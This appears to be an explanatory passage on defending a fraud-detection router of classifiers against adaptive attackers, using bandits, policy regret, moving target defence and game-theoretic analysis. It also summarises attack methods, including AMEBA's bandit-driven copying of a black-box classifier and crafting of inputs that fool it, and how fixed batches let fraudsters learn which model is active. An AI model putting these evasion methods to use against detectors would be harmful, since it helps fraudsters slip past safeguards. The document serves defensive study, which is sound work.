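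Longer batches reduce the second term but increase the first. For Exp3, a batch size of order T^(1/3) balances them and gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). Dekel and others proved in 2014 (cited by Arora, Dinitz and colleagues) that no bandit algorithm can guarantee a lower order in general.

This result holds even when m is unknown, but knowing m allows a much lower bound. For three classifiers and a million messages, the general formula gives batches of 35 messages. If the attacker reacts to the last ten choices, the bound is about 314,000 extra errors. The table shows the bounds for the best batch size when m is known.

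| Past choices the attacker reacts to | Best batch size | Bound on extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 54,000 |
| 10 | 259 | 116,000 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 251,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,580 | 544,000 |

If the service handles 1,000 messages a day and fraudsters take a day to react, the last row applies, and the bound on extra errors is more than half of all messages. Over a thousand times as many messages, the bound per message falls only tenfold. The guarantee is most useful against attackers who react quickly and soon forget.

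Batches also remove most of the protection of a random draw. Suppose one wording fools only classifier H and another fools only J. If the router draws afresh for every message, a fraudster who sends 50 messages gets about 25 through. If it keeps the same classifier for all 50, the fraudster learns from the first message which one it is and gets the other 49 through. The first has an even chance of getting through, so the expected total is 49.5, or 99 per cent. This loss doesn't add to the router's policy regret, because fraudsters would do the same to any fixed classifier.

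A router can avoid this by keeping the same probabilities throughout a batch, rather than the same model. Each arm is then a set of probabilities, such as an even chance of H or J, and the router draws a model afresh for each message. The batch's average loss shows how well those probabilities work once the attacker has adapted to them.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) analyses a more general algorithm that also keeps one policy for a whole period. The paper mentions defence against attackers who probe and adapt as a motivation. The algorithm learns a model of the attacker's responses and ends the period early if the data contradict that model. Its policy regret is of order √T, which is better than T^(2/3), but the theorem needs stronger assumptions. The attacker must have limited memory, follow a fixed response rule, and respond similarly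 to similar policies.

Fraudsters who always target the model with the higher probability break the last condition, because they switch all their effort from H to J when H's probability falls from 51 to 49 per cent. An attacker who shifts effort gradually might satisfy the condition, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test how real attackers behave.

### Planning ahead with a model of the attacker

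Moving target defence, a method from network security, keeps changing a system so that what attackers have learned about it goes out of date. Researchers often treat it as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. The defender chooses the probability of using each configuration, assuming that the attacker will learn these probabilities and pick the best response.

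With this approach, the mail service would work out before any fraud arrives that an even draw between H and J is best. A bandit would have to let some fraud through to learn the same thing. But the plan depends on knowing what the attackers can do and what they want. If the service wrongly believes that nobody can fool J, it will use J for everything, and every message written to fool J will get through.

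Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar (2024), in *A Factored MDP Approach to Moving Target Defense*, describe a defender that doesn't know the attackers' goals. It estimates which types of attacker are active from the attacks that succeed, giving much more weight to recent ones. It then plans a sequence of configurations based on the attacks it expects and the penalty for switching. The model is a Markov decision process, in which each action affects the next situation as well as the immediate reward. "Factored" means that the model describes a configuration by its parts, such as a programming language and a database.

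They simulated a web application with four configurations and a network in which the defender could take two machines offline. They compared their planner with uniform random choice, epsilon-greedy and FPL-MTD, a bandit that adds random noise to its estimates before picking the best option. The table shows the percentage by which the planner's average reward exceeded each alternative's over ten runs of 1,000 steps.

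| Test | Than FPL-MTD | Than epsilon-greedy | Than random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application, new attacker appears | 13 | 34 | 56 |
| Web application, most harmful attacks | 15 | 20 | 52 |
| Network, new attacker appears | 18 | 15 | 23 |
| Network, most harmful attacks | 26 | 12 | 26 |

In the second and fourth tests, the attackers observed the defender's past behaviour and chose whatever would cause the most harm. FPL-MTD did no better than random choice against them in the network. Bose and colleagues suggest that learning methods can stick to outdated patterns, which attackers may exploit. Random choice did much worse in the web application, partly because it ignored switching costs.

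The percentages depend on a baseline of 200 points that the defender receives at every step. If one defence loses 50 points per step and another loses 70, their rewards are 150 and 130. The first defence's reward is 15 per cent higher, but its losses are 29 per cent lower. A different baseline would change all the figures in the table even if the attacks stayed the same. The planner also started with information that a real service might not have, namely the success rates of known types of attacker and the damage they cause.

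The web application and network results may not carry over to choosing among classifiers, because an input that fools one classifier often fools others. An attack on PHP software, by contrast, usually fails if the defender has switched to Python. The simulated web application also had a configuration that the new attacker could not harm, and few pools of classifiers would contain one that is similarly safe.

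Planning does not avoid the impossibility result either. Bose and colleagues prove that every moving target defence with at least two configurations has linear policy regret against some adaptive attacker. Their proof uses the same idea of punishing one particular first choice.

### When both sides learn

An attacker may also use a bandit. *Adversarial Online Learning with Variable Plays in the Pursuit-Evasion Game* (Wang and Masoud, 2021) simulates this in connected-vehicle security. In each of 100,000 rounds, the attacker compromises one of ten locations, such as sensors, and the defender scans one to three of them, two on average. The attacker learns with Exp3, and the defender uses a version of Exp3 that can pick several arms at once. Each side learns only from its own results.

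The defender soon caught the attacker about 20 per cent of the time. Scanning two locations at random would have caught it just as often, so learning gave the defender no advantage in the long run. Learning would have helped against an attacker who kept returning to a favourite location, but this attacker learned to avoid that.

Wang and Masoud also prove that an attacker who always picks the location the defender is least likely to scan does equally well in the long run, provided the average number of scans stays steady. This works against any defender with sublinear regret. The defender can reduce its losses only by scanning more locations or making successful attacks less valuable.

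Again, this is network defence rather than classifier routing. The attacker wants to avoid the locations the defender picks, whereas a fraudster wants to guess which classifier the router will pick. But the conclusion about learning probably carries over to a pool of equally accurate classifiers with no shared weaknesses. The router can do no better there than to pick uniformly at random, which doesn't require a bandit.

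The conflict between ordinary regret and policy regret can also disappear when both sides learn. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that if both players use low-regret algorithms that change their behaviour slowly, both also have low policy regret. Exp3 is one such algorithm. It adjusts its probabilities in small steps, so if one side had made a few different choices, the other would have behaved almost the same way. The theorem considers only the effects of recent choices, so it doesn't rule out harm from an early leak. It also doesn't cover an attacker who reacts abruptly.

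In *AMEBA*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese (2021) use a bandit to attack classifiers. Their attacker can send a limited number of inputs to a classifier and sees only the labels it returns. For each input, the bandit chooses whether to collect a label for training a copy of the classifier or to test whether an input crafted to fool the copy also fools the original. Earlier attacks finished training the copy before they began crafting inputs to fool it.

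AMEBA treats copying the original classifier and crafting inputs to fool it as two arms, and chooses between them by Thompson sampling. A crafted input earns a reward of 1 if it fools the original classifier, and a copying step earns 1 if the copy becomes more accurate. At worst, AMEBA did about as well as an attacker who knew the best moment to switch from copying to crafting, and at best it found many successful inputs that this attacker missed.

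Calzavara and colleagues always attacked one fixed classifier, so they did not test copying a router. A router would make copying harder, because the labels would come from different models. But if it sent 95 per cent of queries to one model, the attacker would probably still end up with a good copy of that model.
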